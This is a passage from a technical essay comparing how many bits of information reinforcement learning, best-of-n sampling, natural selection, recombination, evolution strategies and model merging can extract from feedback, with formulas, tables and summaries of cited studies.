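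The later version gained 4.5 points on average across 16 runs that used attempts written by the earlier version. Its best run went from 13.5% to 80%, while the earlier version's best run ended at 9.5%. Picking the best of 16 runs gives at most 4 bits of information. Random updates evidently moved the later model towards an ability it already had, and 4 bits were enough to select a run where this worked well.

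Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied how reinforcement learning changed the text a model writes. Training raised Qwen3-4B's pass rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model began every response with "Alright", and forcing the untrained model to do the same raised its pass rate to 13.2%, achieving 35% of the gain from training. Specifying that one word from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits.

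The researchers then let the untrained model write each response, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The rule that produced them could still take many bits to describe, because there were about 250 per response and each could depend on all the text before it.

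### Tasks with a known number of bits

Nobody knows how much the model had to learn in these experiments. Thinking Machines Lab suggested a cleaner test in *Tinker*, a call for community projects. Reinforcement learning would have to find a random sequence of numbers, and researchers would compare its speed with the theory.

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a test of this kind, in which a small neural network had to memorize one random value from 1 to N. In one version the network saw the value, and in another it only learned whether its guess was right. The last column below divides the bits in the value by the number of rewarded episodes.

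| N | Bits in the value | Episodes with the value shown | Episodes with a right-or-wrong reward | Bits per rewarded episode |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 19 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 129 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 9.0 | 2 | 599 | 0.015 |

The network did slightly worse than random search. It needed more than N episodes at every size, while random guessing takes N on average and trying each value once takes about half as many. The blogger takes the growth in rewarded episodes, roughly N^0.89, as a sign that the network did slightly better, but the exponent falls below 1 because a fixed overhead makes up a larger share of the total on small problems.

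The post also predicts a 6.6-fold advantage for supervised learning at N = 100, on the assumption that each reward supplies a full bit. The measured advantage was 65-fold, which fits the entropy limit, since the reward for a guess with a 1% chance of being right supplies at most 0.08 bits.

A third version rewarded guesses for being close. Such a reward can carry more bits, but the network needed 7,004 episodes at N = 10 and had not succeeded after 10,000 at the larger values of N. The blogger thinks it got stuck making guesses that earned partial rewards.

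The study usefully demonstrates arithmetic that follows from its set-up, but it is weak evidence about language models. It is one person's blog post, and it reports 60 runs, although three methods, three sizes and ten repeats would make 90. The same test on a language model succeeded in only 3 of 120 runs, and none of those 3 used supervised learning, so the language-model set-up had failed.

A Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, varied the richness of the reward on a real task. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with a grade for the final answer, a score for each reasoning step, or a score from a larger model for each token. If richer rewards write more bits into the model, they should eventually need larger adapters. Gernitis tested each reward with five adapter ranks from 1 to 256 and with full training, repeating each setup three times, for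 a total of 54 runs.

Rank-1 training did about as well as full training with every kind of reward. With final-answer grades, rank 1 scored 55.0% and full training 55.3%, up from 37.5% before training. With token scores, they scored 42.7% and 42.0%. Step scores worked at first, but the model learned to write more and more steps until it ran out of space before answering, and accuracy fell to about zero.

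The experiment was probably too small to refute the link between bits and adapter size, although Gernitis concludes that it does. Each run made 1,600 attempts, so final-answer grades supplied at most 1,600 bits. Token scores would have supplied about 2.5 million bits if each token gave one bit and every response reached the maximum length. A rank-1 adapter on a model of similar size has 1.15 million weights, according to Tan and colleagues, and can store at least 2.3 million bits. Even the smallest adapter could therefore store nearly all the bits that token scores could have supplied. The project also used only 100 test questions, so it could detect only fairly large differences. It does show that a reward with more bits can teach a model less if those bits favour the wrong behaviour.

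### Bits needed and bits retained

If an adapter that holds C bits reaches a given score, then C bits are enough to reach that score from that base model. This sets no lower limit, because a better-designed adapter might need fewer. The adapter's capacity also doesn't show how many bits the grades supplied. In the one-problem run, a few bits of feedback accompanied a large gain. The GSM8K run used up to 90,000 bits of feedback to train an adapter that could hold 208.

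A small adapter also doesn't show what full training stores. On the GSM8K schedule, full training could change all 7.6 billion weights, but the grades could still supply at most 90,000 bits, or one bit for every 84,000 weights. Most of the change in the weights would reflect which attempts the model happened to sample. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that adapters and full training leave weight matrices with very different structure, so models with equal scores may have changed in different ways. The change in behaviour also depends on the adapter. In short runs with small models, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) found in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* that the KL divergence from the original model grew with the adapter's rank.

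A failure with a small adapter would also be ambiguous, because training may not find a solution even if one exists. Tan and colleagues compared two adapters on the same model, each with about 400,000 weights. The adapter on the layers that process each token separately stored 2.27 bits per weight, while the one on the layers that combine information across tokens stored 0.53.

Tan and colleagues came closest to measuring retained information directly. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning, and both reached about 94% accuracy. They measured how many fewer bits the model needed to encode answers from its training set than comparable answers it had not seen. After they subtracted the same gap for models trained on other sums, the supervised model had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and the reinforcement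 learning model had stored about 57 bits from 48,000 graded attempts. This measure excludes what the model learned about addition in general.

They also planted secrets, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. Supervised learning stored 92% of the bits in these codes, and reinforcement learning stored none. For a code that appeared 64 times in the data, the model made 1,536 guesses during reinforcement learning, and at most ten were right. That was too few for the model to learn to do even as well as guessing uniformly at random among the hundred possible codes.

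These codes test the case in which rewards are rarest. A fuller test would use information that the model can easily discover through trial and error. Researchers could write 1,000 yes-or-no questions, choose the accepted answers by coin toss, and train a model on pass-or-fail grades alone. If the model starts at even odds, one attempt per question would supply 1,000 bits. If the trained model gave every accepted answer a probability of 90%, encoding the answers using the model's probabilities would take 152 bits instead of 1,000, so the weights would have retained 848 bits. Repeating the test with different numbers of attempts would show how much of the information in the feedback the weights retain. Repeating it with 13 weights, a rank-1 adapter and full training would show how much retention depends on the number of weights trained.

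Such a test measures memory for arbitrary facts. To measure a skill, researchers would have to make the secret a rule, for example one of 1,024 scoring rules, drawn at random and applied to every task. They would then try to identify the rule from the trained model's answers to new questions, as Bob does from a single fly. They could recover at most 10 bits, however many attempts the training had used.

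## Whether survival of the fittest and best-of-n sampling obey the same limit

Truncation selection and best-of-n sampling both improve results by discarding candidates. In truncation selection, a breeder keeps only the best animals, for example the top half of a flock. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. The model learns nothing from this because its weights don't change, but developers can then train it to imitate the winning answers, as Meta did with Llama 2.

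### One formula for both

Give every possible candidate a rank u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), scaled so that a random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere in between. Selection multiplies the probability of each rank by a weight w(u), which averages 1 over all ranks. The distribution shift, in bits, is then

D = ∫ w(u) log₂ w(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Truncation selection that keeps the top fraction a of a large population gives the survivors a weight of 1/a and everyone else a weight of 0. Only the top fraction contributes to the integral, so

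D = a × (1/a) × log₂(1/a) = log₂(1/a).

This is Kimura's conversion from deaths to bits again: 1 bit for keeping the best half, and 4 bits for keeping the best sixteenth.

In best-of-n sampling, the winner ranks below u only if all n answers do, which has a probability of uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density w(u) = n·uⁿ⁻¹. Putting this into the integral gives

D = log₂ n + (n − 1) ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log₂ u du = log₂ n − (n − 1)/(n ln 2).

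This comes to 0.28 bits for the best of 2 and 2.65 bits for the best of 16.

Survival of the fittest and best-of-n sampling obey the same limit. If selection keeps one of every m candidates, it can make no candidate more than m times as likely as before, so it shifts the distribution by at most log₂ m bits. Truncation selection, which keeps only the fittest 1/m of a population, reaches this limit when the population is large. Best-of-n sampling, where m = n, falls short of it by (n − 1)/(n ln 2) bits, a gap that approaches 1.44 bits as n grows.

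Keeping the best half of a large population yields more than three times as many bits as keeping the best of 2, though both discard half the candidates. Every survivor in the large population has to be better than the median, whereas the winner of a pair only has to beat one random rival, and a quarter of the time both are below the median. The difference shrinks as the group gets larger: the distribution of a random survivor shifts by about 0.7 bits if selection keeps the best 8 of 16, and by 0.96 bits if it keeps the best 500 of 1,000.

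### When the best-of-n formula is exact

Many papers on language models treated the best-of-n formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound for models with a finite number of possible outputs. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With 16 samples, the better output is almost certain to be chosen, so its probability rises from one half to nearly 1. That is a shift of just under 1 bit, but the formula gives 2.65. The gap grows without limit as more samples are added, because the formula keeps growing while the true shift never exceeds 1 bit.

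The formula fails here because the samples repeat each other. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ/ln 2 bits. For 16 samples from a model whose most likely answer has a one-in-a-million chance, that is less than a thousandth of a bit. The error is usually small for long answers, since a model rarely writes the same page twice, but it may be larger for short factual ones. In their tests of Google's Gemma model on prompts such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples.

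Mroueh (2024) states in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact if no two outputs have the same score and the distribution of scores is continuous, with no gaps or jumps. A real model has a finite vocabulary, so it can only approximate these conditions.

Pass-or-fail scores are far from meeting these conditions, because all successes tie. Suppose a model passes one time in eight and writes eight answers, and the program picks at random among those with the top score. The pass rate rises to 66%. The shift is 1.1 bits, while the formula gives 1.7. The shift can't exceed log₂ 8, or 3 bits, however many answers the model writes, because its original pass rate is one in eight. It reaches that limit when success is certain.

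### How much score a bit buys

The bits measure how far selection has moved the distribution, but a breeder or developer cares more about how much better the candidates are. The usual measure is selection intensity, the rise in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores before selection. Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, collects the formulas for the common methods. For scores that follow a bell curve, keeping the top fraction a has an intensity of

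I = φ(z)/a,

where z is the cutoff that a fraction a of the curve lies above, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. For the best half, this gives the 0.8 standard deviations in MacKay's analysis.

Designers of genetic algorithms also use tournament selection, picking a few members of the population at random and making the best one a parent. Tournament selection is an older name for best-of-n sampling. Its intensity is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0.56 for n = 2.

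| Candidates per one kept | Top fraction: bits | Top fraction: gain in standard deviations | Best-of-n: bits | Best-of-n: gain in standard deviations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.97 | 2.65 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 2.67 | 5.22 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 3.37 | 8.52 | 3.24 |

Best-of-n sampling raises the score slightly less per candidate than selection with a sharp cutoff, but more per bit. The best of 4 candidates is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for 0.92 bits, while the top half averages only 0.80 above it for a full bit. A sharp cutoff gives equal weight to the best candidate and one just above the line, so some of the bits go into excluding mediocre candidates without favouring excellent ones.

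Mroueh proves a ceiling on this exchange. If the scores have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, a shift of D bits can raise the average by at most

√(2 ln 2 · D) ≈ 1.18·√D standard deviations.

One bit can therefore produce a gain of at most 1.18 standard deviations, whatever the selection method. The proof compares two distributions and uses no property of language models, so the limit also applies to animals. However, a population with a few extreme outliers can exceed it.

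The method that reaches this ceiling when scores follow a bell curve multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets the strength of selection. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, which is common when the reward comes from human preferences, ideally produces the same result. Natural selection does too if each good gene multiplies an organism's fitness by the same factor.

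The ceiling also explains why stronger selection brings diminishing gains. Examining n candidates can shift the distribution by at most log₂ n bits, so the gain is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations. This ceiling is 2.35 for 16 candidates and 3.72 for 1,000, somewhat above the true values in the table. Doubling the ceiling for 16 candidates would take 16⁴, or 65,536, candidates. In best-of-n, the second sample raises the expected score by 0.56 standard deviations, the sixteenth by 0.03, and the thousandth by about 0.0003.

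The comparison is similar when measured in bits per candidate. Truncation yields 0.5 bits per birth when it keeps one candidate in two or one in four, 0.25 when it keeps one in 16, and 0.01 when it keeps one in 1,000. Best-of-n peaks at 0.23 bits per sample with n = 5 and then declines.

A genetic algorithm can select more strongly without extra births by running larger tournaments on organisms it has already scored. Cantú-Paz uses the formula (π/2)·√l/I for the number of generations needed to perfect a string of l genes under free mixing. For 500 genes, this is about 62 generations with tournaments of two and 20 with tournaments of 16. But stronger selection also uses up variation faster, and the population may become uniform before it reaches a good solution. A larger population reduces this risk but requires more births. Hledík and colleagues point out that in artificial breeding, selection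 beyond an optimal strength speeds up the immediate response but reduces the total long-term response.

These gains are in the score used for selection, which may differ from the quality we want to improve. If half the variance in the animals' scores comes from luck or upbringing, parents 0.8 standard deviations above average have offspring only 0.4 above it. Best-of-n has the same weakness when the scorer is an imperfect model of human preferences, because some of the winning answers have scores that are too high. Mroueh derives a smaller bound on the gain in true quality in this case. In earlier experiments, other researchers had found that pushing a model far enough towards a high proxy score reduced true quality.

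### Keeping only the successes

When attempts are graded pass or fail, developers often keep all passing attempts and discard the rest. If a fraction p of attempts pass, this is truncation selection with a = p, so the distribution of kept attempts shifts by log₂(1/p) bits. Beirami and colleagues analyse a version in which the model keeps trying until an answer reaches a threshold. Each kept answer takes 1/p attempts on average, so the yield is p·log₂(1/p) bits per attempt.

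They also found a way to estimate the shift without knowing p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the first success comes on attempt M, the estimate in bits is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1)) / ln 2. A success on the fourth attempt gives 2.6 bits, and a success on the first gives zero. Single estimates are crude, but their expected value is exactly log₂(1/p), so averaging over many runs makes the estimate accurate.

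Sampling until an answer passes a threshold improves answers more than best-of-n does for the same average number of attempts. With an average of 16 attempts per answer, the threshold's answer beats one from the unselected model 97% of the time, compared with 94% for best-of-16. The threshold also shifts the distribution of answers more, by 4 bits instead of 2.65. Beirami and colleagues therefore favour best-of-n when developers want to change the model's behaviour as little as possible, and a threshold when computation is the main constraint.

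The yield from kept successes is always below H(p), the entropy limit on what a pass-or-fail grade can supply.

| Share kept, p | Bits per candidate kept | Bits per attempt, p·log₂(1/p) | Entropy of the grade, H(p) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.066 | 0.081 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 0.000020 | 0.000021 |

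The difference, (1 − p)·log₂[1/(1 − p)], is the information in the failures. It is small when success is rare, but when the model nearly always succeeds, it is most of the information, and an algorithm that trains only on successes misses it. Such an algorithm gets at most 0.53 bits per attempt, when 37% of attempts succeed.

The table applies to births and deaths too. In Yudkowsky's example of a couple with 16 young and two survivors, p is one eighth. Each survivor represents 3 bits of selection, or 0.38 bits per offspring, and the list of who survived carries 0.54 bits per offspring. For a couple with four young and two survivors, each survivor represents only 1 bit, but that is 0.5 bits per offspring, and the list carries 1 bit per offspring. Large litters therefore give more bits per generation but fewer per birth. A fish that lays two million eggs for two survivors has the same p as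 a model with a one-in-a-million pass rate.

Survival of the fittest and best-of-n sampling share a limit when bits are counted per offspring and per episode. An offspring that either survives or dies supplies at most one bit, and so does an episode that either passes or fails. In MacKay's example, the list of survivors and the bound of Hledík and colleagues both come to about one bit per offspring, the same as the maximum for episodes with a 50% pass rate. The older figure of "one bit per generation" applies to a single parent, and a generation can contain millions of offspring.

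### How much of the feedback selection uses

The two processes can differ greatly in how much of that feedback they retain. MacKay's sexual population kept less than 1% of it. In Tan and colleagues' addition experiment, the model stored about a thousandth of a bit per graded attempt, not counting what it learned about addition in general.

Luck is one reason for the loss in nature. Suppose half the young die, and a useful gene variant raises its carriers' chance of survival from 45% to 55%. If half the young carry the variant at birth, 55% of the survivors will carry it. That is a shift of 0.007 bits, although the list of which offspring survived still contains a full bit per offspring. A grader that gives the wrong mark 45% of the time would provide just as little information about an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. The 2025 paper *Substitution load revisited* argues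 that a large share of deaths can depend on genes, but one bit per offspring requires every death to depend on them.

A single gene also can't gain much information in one generation, even in a large population. *Selection As Noisy Channel* gives a rough estimate of ½·log₂(1 + N·V) bits per generation, where N is the population size and V is the variance of the logarithm of fitness. For 1,000 clones with two equally common variants, a 1% advantage gives 0.018 bits, the same as the bound of Hledík and colleagues. A 20% advantage gives 1.6 bits, compared with their bound of 6 bits. The estimate grows only logarithmically with population size, which is another reason a population needs many genes to learn much.

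Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, compared natural selection with a learner designed to extract information quickly. They simulated selection with the Moran model, a standard model in which one organism gives birth and one dies at each step. Fitter organisms were more likely to give birth, while deaths were random. The population of 1,000 started with equal numbers of types A and B, one twice as fit as the other, and the task was to find out which was fitter. The researchers treated the share of A in the population as a degree of confidence that A was fitter.

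The rival method assigned a probability to each hypothesis. Before each step, it chose the mix of A and B that would make one birth and death most informative, then used the outcome to update the probabilities by Bayes' theorem. Averaged over 12,000 trials, its confidence levelled off after about 100 steps, whereas selection took about 10,000 steps, or ten generations.

Selection leaves most of the available evidence about which type is fitter unused. In an evenly mixed population, the number of As rises with probability 1/3 and falls with probability 1/6 if A is fitter, and the reverse if B is. Each step therefore supplies a sixth of a bit of evidence on average. If the mix stayed even for 1,000 steps, an observer's odds in favour of the correct type would grow by a factor of about 2¹⁶⁷. Over the same period, selection roughly doubles the ratio of As to Bs if A is fitter.

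But the comparison is partly unfair to selection. Each step changes the population by at most one organism in 1,000, so the share of A needs at least 500 steps to go from 50% to 100%, however clear the evidence is. Most of the evidence is also redundant, because the answer is only one bit. Selection did much better when Miller-Dickson and colleagues counted the majority type as its answer. Over the first 150 steps, its error rate was then close to that of a Bayesian learner that observed the population as it evolved naturally, and lower than that of one that chose the mix at random. The best learner's advantage seems to have come mainly from choosing better experiments, since it could reset the population to the most informative mix before every birth, which a natural population can't do.

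Selection was also steadier than the Bayesian learner, whose confidence fluctuated much more from trial to trial. Miller-Dickson and colleagues speculate that a slow response protects a population from settling too early on the wrong type.

McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of information acquisition by natural selection*, judged selection by growth and reached a more favourable conclusion. They first tested Kimura's relation between information gained and fitness lost on *Escherichia coli* bacteria with mutations in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and found that the relation did not hold. They replaced it with regret, a measure from machine learning theory that compares a learner's results with those of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Using regret, they derived general bounds on the growth a population loses while learning by selection,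 and these bounds accounted for the experiments. They conclude that selection is asymptotically optimal for the problem a population faces, and that no other algorithm can consistently beat it in general.

A simple case shows why selection does well on this measure. Suppose the type that turns out best makes up one organism in 1,024 of a large clonal population. Its descendants will always number 1/1,024 of what a population starting at the same size but made up only of that type would have reached, and the other types can only add to the total. The population therefore never falls more than ten doublings behind, even if the environment keeps changing. Over 1,000 generations, that is an average loss of at most a hundredth of a doubling per generation.

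The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Miller-Dickson and colleagues asked how quickly a learner could identify the better type if it were free to experiment. A population, however, has to survive with the types it already has while it learns, and each organism used for an informative experiment leaves one fewer of the type that currently seems best. Under that constraint, using only a small part of the available information can still be close to the best policy. The simple argument about doublings holds only for clones, though, because recombination would break up the best type instead of letting its descendants accumulate.

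## Whether parallel training has a counterpart to sexual recombination

Recombination breaks up the best genomes, but it also puts each gene variant into many different genomes, so selection can act on the variant's average effect. Livnat and Papadimitriou's *Sex as an Algorithm* compares how clonal and sexual populations could test whether a new variant is better than the old one. Among clones, a mutation stays in the genome where it arose, so a fair test would need the same mutation in many genomes. In a sexual population, one copy is enough, because after about log n generations, where n is the number of genes the variant interacts with, its carriers are a sample of all the gene combinations the population could produce.

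The same births also test every other gene. In MacKay's example with 1,000 genes, half of the 2,000 random children carry the good variant of any given gene. After selection, about 513 of the 1,000 survivors carry it, give or take 11. Roughly 87% of the good variants therefore become more common in one round, although the only feedback on each child is whether it survived.

A breeder could instead test each gene separately, by breeding two organisms that differ only in that gene and comparing their fitness. If fitness involves no luck, this test always finds the better variant. But if luck adds as much variation to the scores as the genes do, the test is right only 52% of the time, while 79% of the good variants still become more common in the mixed population. The mixed population does better here because each child counts towards all 1,000 comparisons, rather than just one.

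Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, tested whether this still works when genes interact. They gave every combination of up to 20 genes its own random chance of survival, then adjusted the values so that one variant was better than its rival on average. With 16 genes and 2,000 organisms, only about 4% of the 65,536 possible genotypes appeared, yet a variant with a 1.1% average advantage still gained on its rival in 58% of trials. In simulations without random drift, variants with an advantage of at least 8% gained on their rivals in 98% to 100% of trials. Adding more genes did not lower the success rate.

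### The update at each gene

*Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) showed that under weak selection, where all genotypes have nearly the same fitness, each gene in a sexual population follows a known learning algorithm called multiplicative weights. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), by the same four researchers, had derived the result for two genes.

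Let xᵢ be the share of variant i at the first gene and yⱼ the share of variant j at the second. A genome with both has fitness 1 + sΔᵢⱼ, where s is small and Δᵢⱼ lies between −1 and 1. If the variants combine at random, the average effect of variant i across its partners is

mᵢ = Σⱼ yⱼΔᵢⱼ,

and its share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(1 + s·mᵢ) / (1 + s·m̄),

where m̄ is the average of mᵢ over all variants of the gene. Suppose s is 1%, and two equally common variants have average effects of +0.6 and −0.2. The better one's share rises from 50% to 50.2%.

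Multiplicative weights applies the same rule to repeated choices, such as how a gambler divides a stake among several options. It keeps regret low, and regret is the shortfall that McGee and colleagues measured for selection. For a gene with two variants that start out equally common, this shortfall is never more than one doubling, however many generations pass.

This guarantee is limited because it compares each variant only against the partners that occurred, so a population can satisfy it and still settle on a mediocre combination of genes. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, make a similar criticism: the guarantee follows whenever the population settles, whatever it settles on. They also show that selection can make variants at different genes correlated, which contradicts the assumption of random combination. But they prove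 that a version of the update holds without assuming random combination or weak selection, for any number of genes and any rate of recombination.

*Game changing mutation* objects that the 2014 paper does not prove that the population settles down or that fitness always rises. Meir and Parkes cite earlier work that proved the population settles down when selection is weak.

Meir and Parkes note that asexual populations also follow multiplicative weights, but with a single learner whose options are whole genomes. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model resembles this case, since it reweights whole outputs. A training counterpart to sex would have to evaluate many parts separately and recombine them in each round.

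### Averaging over a batch of attempts

The most common form of parallel training comes close to sexual recombination. A policy gradient uses each episode's single advantage value to adjust every weight. Averaging these adjustments over a batch preserves their useful part and reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so 2,048 independent episodes give half as much noise as 512.

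The model's distribution over outputs corresponds to the gene pool, and each attempt is a new draw from it. A particular choice, such as trying a substitution in an algebra problem, therefore appears alongside different choices in different attempts. Drawing new attempts leaves the expected pass rate unchanged, just as recombination creates variation without lowering average fitness.

A simple model makes the parallel exact. Suppose each attempt consists of G independent yes-or-no choices, each right half the time, and the reward is the number of right choices. The correlation between any one choice and the reward is 1/√G, because all G choices contribute equally to the reward's variance. A batch of B attempts estimates this correlation with an error of about 1/√B. The ratio of signal to noise for each choice is therefore

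(1/√G) / (1/√B) = √(B/G).

With 2,000 attempts and 1,000 choices, the ratio is 1.4. For MacKay's population, the same numbers give about 1.1, because survival shows only whether a child ranked in the top or bottom half.

The square root of batch size describes how reliable each estimate is, while MacKay's square root of genome size, √G, describes the total gain. Each of the G choices improves by an amount proportional to 1/√G, so the total gain is proportional to √G. With a million choices and still only 2,000 attempts, each estimate would have the right sign only about 52% of the time, but the expected total gain from the first update would be about 32 times as large as with 1,000 choices.

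This root applies to the number of choices in an attempt, not the number of weights, so under this model a larger network gives no speedup. The result also depends on the reward being additive. If a proof passes only when all 1,000 steps are right, and each step is right half the time, every attempt will almost certainly fail and the batch will contain no signal.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy varies the weights instead of the outputs. It makes N copies of the model, adds a small random number to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies on a set of problems. It then moves the original model by the average of these random changes, weighted by score:

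Δθ = (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N).

Here θ is the list of weights, εᵢ is the random change in copy i, Zᵢ is that copy's score in standard deviations above the group's average, and α sets the step size. The new model is in effect a child of all N copies. The method tests each weight's change alongside random changes in all the other weights, much as selection in a sexual population tests a gene variant alongside varying combinations of other genes. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that the number of copies plays the same role as the number of attempts in a policy gradient update.

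Researchers had long assumed that evolution strategies could not train networks with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained such networks with only 30 copies. Earlier studies had used thousands of copies for much smaller networks. They compared the method with GRPO, a common policy gradient method that scores each attempt against others at the same problem. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, ran an independent comparison on Qwen3-4B, also with 30 copies.

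| Model and task | Before training | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.1% | 14.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.2% | 66.8% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 8.1% | 61.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, Countdown | 20.5% | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 61.8% | 74.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 63.4% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, reading comprehension | 83.7% | 88.1% | 86.6% |

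Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model but used one setting for all the evolution strategy runs, so poor tuning of GRPO is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Hoy and colleagues found smaller gaps between the two methods. When they trained a model on the four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose slightly with GRPO.

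In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) reduced the computing resources needed for large populations by restricting the change in each weight matrix to rank 1, as in the smallest LoRA adapters. Their method, EGGROLL, raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME. In a Countdown test with equal hardware and time, EGGROLL scored 35% and GRPO scored 23%. Part of that advantage came from parallelism, since a graphics processor could run 1,024 attempts at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO.

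### Copies that are all worse than the original

Random changes to the weights resemble mutation more than recombination, because they are usually harmful. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) tracked what share of the 30 altered copies scored higher than the original during training. Partway through the runs on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, that share fell to almost zero, yet the original kept improving.

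This can happen because the scores still rank the copies. Even if all 30 are worse than the original, the changes in the least damaged copies are more likely to point in a useful direction, and averaging cancels much of the damage. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best copy's change, scaled down to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the average. Smaller random changes produced more copies that beat the original, but progress was slower because noise in the scores hid the differences between copies.

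A natural population could not easily use this method, because the damaged offspring would be the next generation. An evolution strategy discards them and keeps only the average.

The estimated direction of improvement becomes less accurate as the number of weights grows. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that when the reward changes linearly with the weights, the squared error of the estimated direction is about d/N times the squared length of the true one, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. Restricting the changes to rank 1 adds about 0.1% to this error for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Dailey and colleagues find the same scaling. With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the model moves about √(d/N), or 15,000, units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one.

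The method works anyway because most irrelevant directions hardly affect performance. In the analysis by Dailey and colleagues, the expected gain per update is approximately

αS − α²K/(2N),

where S depends on how steeply the reward rises and how clearly the scores reveal it, and K is the total downward curvature of the reward. The first term does not depend on the number of copies. Once N is large enough to make the second term small, more copies add little, and in their experiments the gain levelled off at around 30. By contrast, MacKay's condition of about √G organisms would call for 84,000 copies if every one of the seven billion weights were a gene that mattered.

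*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to measuring a benefit of model size. As the model gets larger, small populations come closer to the reward that a population of 64 achieves. Larger models can therefore use fewer copies, but the saving is not a square-root law, and larger models may start out better at the task. The number of copies required also depends on how the algorithm scales the scores. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained capable models with two copies after they stopped standardizing the scores. With two copies, standardized scores are always +1 and −1 unless they tie, so a difference of one problem causes as large a step as a difference of 100.

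Each update also uses only part of the information in the grades. In the runs by Dailey and colleagues, 30 copies each answered 800 problems, which gave 24,000 grades per update, but the update used only each copy's total. Each total has 801 possible values, so the 30 totals together carry at most 289 bits.

### Merging and copying whole models

Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models, usually by averaging them. Hoy and colleagues merged two models trained from the same Qwen3-4B model, one with GRPO and one with an evolution strategy, in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. On every task, the merged models scored close to or above the average of the two original models' scores, weighted in the same proportions.

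This result is still limited evidence that merging can do what recombination does. Both parents had trained on the same four tasks, so the test could not show whether a merged model inherits different skills from each parent. The evolution strategy had also moved its model about 94 times as far from the starting point as GRPO had, mostly in directions with little effect, so halving that movement may have done little harm.

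The gene pool in merging is the set of trained models, but averaging reduces its variation faster than recombination does. In MacKay's model, a child gets one parent's variant of each gene, so the differences remain available to later generations, whereas averaging replaces the parents' values for each weight with their midpoint. If the models in a large set merge in random pairs, the variance of each weight halves every round, and less than a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds. New training has to replace the lost variation. Merging did no harm in the test by Hoy and colleagues, but the test provides no estimate of how the speed of learning depends on the number of weights.

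Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, has even less in common with sex. Several models train at the same time with different settings, such as the learning rate. At intervals, the algorithm replaces the weights and settings of the weaker models with those of stronger ones, then changes the settings slightly at random. The set of models again corresponds to the gene pool, but each copy comes from a single parent. The random changes can lower performance, as mutations can, although ordinary training improves every model between rounds.

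If the worst fifth of the models copy the best fifth, the best models double their share, the middle ones keep theirs and the worst disappear, which shifts the distribution by 0.4 bits. This is selection among clones, and a larger network does not raise the figure because selection acts on whole models.

### What backpropagation adds

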